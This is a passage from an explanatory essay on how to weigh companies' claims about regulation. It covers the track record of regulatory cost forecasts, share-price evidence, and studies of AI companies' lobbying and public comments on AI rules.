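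### How accurate cost forecasts have been

A company that objects to a rule usually says the rule is bad and also makes factual claims, such as how much the rule will cost. Its opinion of the rule mostly reflects how the rule affects the company, but anyone can later check the factual claims against what happened.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, mainly on the environment and safety at work. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. These forecasts came from regulatory agencies, so the result doesn't prove that companies exaggerate. In a 1999 draft of the study, Harrington and colleagues explain that they left out industry's own forecasts because companies might overstate costs for strategic reasons.

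Total cost can also be lower than expected because companies don't comply. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million altogether. The total would fall to $10 million if the equipment cost half as much as expected or if half the plants ignored the rule, but in the second case the public would get only half the benefit. Something similar happened with a 1976 rule on coke ovens, where industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

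The results are different for unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the two American agencies with the most rules in the study, often estimated unit costs accurately, and they overestimated them about as often as they underestimated them. But agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as permits that companies can trade.

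There is less evidence about companies' own forecasts. The 1999 draft describes a 1980 study by the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with the spending that industries later reported. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and more were too high than too low. Industry's overestimates were "somewhat larger". Harrington and colleagues warn that the data were too aggregated to support firm conclusions.

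Some industry forecasts were much further off. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, early industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By early 1999, a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. The companies may have been honest in their estimates, since the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from smoke worked better than anyone had assumed, and some plants could burn far more low-sulphur coal in old boilers than engineers had expected.

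Users of a harmful substance can also adapt in simple ways that forecasts miss. When the government considered a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that at least 17,000 animals would have to be destroyed. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

If an industry warns of ruinous costs and wins a delay, it may use the extra time to find a cheaper way to comply. People will then say that the industry exaggerated, although the rule might have cost nearly as much as the industry predicted if the government had acted at once. Harrington and colleagues raise this possibility about CFCs. Companies put great effort into finding alternatives while the EPA was still writing its rule.

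Whether a company gains by overstating or understating its costs depends on the type of rule. If regulators plan to charge a fee for each ton of pollution, a company gains by saying that cleaning up is cheap, because a low fee will then seem sufficient. If they plan to issue a limited number of permits, it gains by saying that cleaning up is expensive, because regulators may then issue more. The economist Evan Kwerel worked this out in 1977. So an observer who always lowers companies' cost estimates would sometimes make them less accurate.

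Agencies' forecasts also depend on companies, since industry supplies most of the data, directly or indirectly. A study of American water-pollution limits in the 1970s found that the affected industries wrote most of the comments on the drafts. The limits became looser and the cost estimates rose between the first documents and the final rules.

Later research weakened the conclusion that cost forecasts are usually too high. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons in nine case studies and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. They judged that the EPA had probably overestimated unit costs for at least some companies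 under four rules and underestimated them under two, but they could not say whether its forecasts are generally too high or too low.

Fraas and colleagues found that companies complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways the EPA had not expected. For a 2004 rule on car paint, the EPA thought most plants would install expensive equipment to capture fumes. Instead, carmakers worked with their suppliers to change the paint, often for all their plants at once, which was much cheaper. For a 2010 rule on renewable fuel, by contrast, the EPA probably forecast costs that were too low. It expected large amounts of ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but producers never managed to make it cheaply on that scale.

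A company may be unsure how it will comply, so its cost estimate can be honest and still far off. It is often most useful to ask whether the rule would be worthwhile even at the cost its opponents claim. Suppose a company says a rule will cost $300 million. If the benefits are likely to be $500 million, regulators don't need to settle who is right about the cost. If the benefits are likely to be $200 million, the estimate matters, and someone should check it against actual prices, as the CPSC did with toy-testing laboratories. Simply halving the company's figure and leaving the benefits at $200 million would be a mistake, because both may depend on how many companies obey the rule.

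### What share prices add

Investors have money at stake when a government announces a rule, so researchers can use share prices to measure the rule's effect on companies without relying on what those companies say. Kennard did this for the 2009 climate bill.

Share prices could expose some false statements. If a company says a rule would ruin it, but its shares hardly move on the day the rule unexpectedly passes, investors do not believe the company. If a company says it supports a rule despite the great cost to itself, but its shares rise, it may be hoping the rule will raise its rivals' costs.

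The method works badly when investors already expect the rule. Suppose a law would cost a company worth $100 billion about $1 billion, and investors think it has a 30% chance of passing. The share price already reflects an expected loss of $300 million. If the law passes, the company's value falls by the remaining $700 million, or about 0.7%. If investors had thought the chance was 90%, it would fall by only 0.1%. Ordinary news about sales or interest rates can easily move a share price by more than either amount.

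Some studies have looked at companies that a rule helps. One, reviewed by Fraas and colleagues, examined how the 2010 renewable fuel rule affected the value of biofuel companies, whose product the rule makes others buy. Share prices can reflect risk as well as expected cost. Harrington and colleagues cite research suggesting that uncertainty about who will pay to clean up old pollution can lower a company's value. A liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 might therefore raise a developer's value even if no disaster happened.

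For frontier AI, there has been little share-price data for this method to use. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Illinois was debating its bills in the spring of 2026. Google and Meta did, but a yearly audit costing a few million dollars would be far too small an expense to have a detectable effect on their share prices. Even a perfect measure would show only how a rule affects the companies themselves.

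### Research on AI companies' influence

Researchers looking at AI rules have mostly studied how companies influence them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a way industry gains influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research, and 9 the management of information. These counts reflect what the experts worried about a year before California enacted SB 53 and do not measure how often any of the methods worked.

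The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. David Sacks, in his complaint about Anthropic, instead feared strict rules that would hurt start-ups. If the experts were right, companies can capture policy by defeating a good bill as well as by writing a bad one. Someone who looks for capture only where companies support a rule would miss the cases where their opposition succeeded.

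In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted methods of influence into 27 types and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They counted 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around existing law, including disputed readings of privacy and copyright law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

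These counts can't show how far companies have captured AI policy, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. News articles are also an uneven sample, since reporters write more about conflict than about routine meetings. The argument that a rule stifles innovation is sometimes correct. Apple used it against the USB-C rule, where the risk was real but hard to measure. Counting how often companies make this argument doesn't show how often it is correct.

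Birhane and colleagues give a reason to be careful about where one learns of companies' positions. They cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Readers of such coverage will usually learn what companies think of a rule before they hear from anyone else.

Companies also send written comments to regulators, and readers can see what evidence those comments offer. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

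| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Citations in comments of equal length, as a multiple of the number in companies' comments. Trade associations' figure for research, and universities' and government bodies' figures for legal sources, are not statistically distinguishable from companies'.*

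Tran and colleagues found that companies cited less in their comments than every other kind of organisation did, so the comments offer little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as companies did, which suggests that companies leave much of the legal argument to them. This is another reason to read an association's letter and its members' statements together.

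Companies also cited themselves in about half of their comments, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations, and more of those 38 were civil society groups than companies. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this comparison only as a direction for further study.

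A comment with few citations can still contain good evidence, such as a company's own test results or costs, which could be more useful to a regulator than ten published papers. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. Their study excluded reports that commenters had attached, so it may have missed some of the evidence companies supplied.

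The biggest limitation for the rule of thumb is that the data do not record each commenter's position, so they can't show whether companies that opposed an AI rule offered better or worse evidence than companies that supported it. For tobacco, Tran and colleagues report that a study of comments on federal rules found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. That is a reason to check the opponents' claims, though a rule can be bad even if its opponents argue badly.

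None of these studies compares companies' positions on AI rules with how the rules turned out, so none can supply a likelihood ratio for AI rules. Most of the rules are too new to judge. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Researchers could already record what each company said about each bill, when it said it, and which alternative it preferred. If they waited until the results were known, they would be tempted to choose the bills and statements that made the best story.
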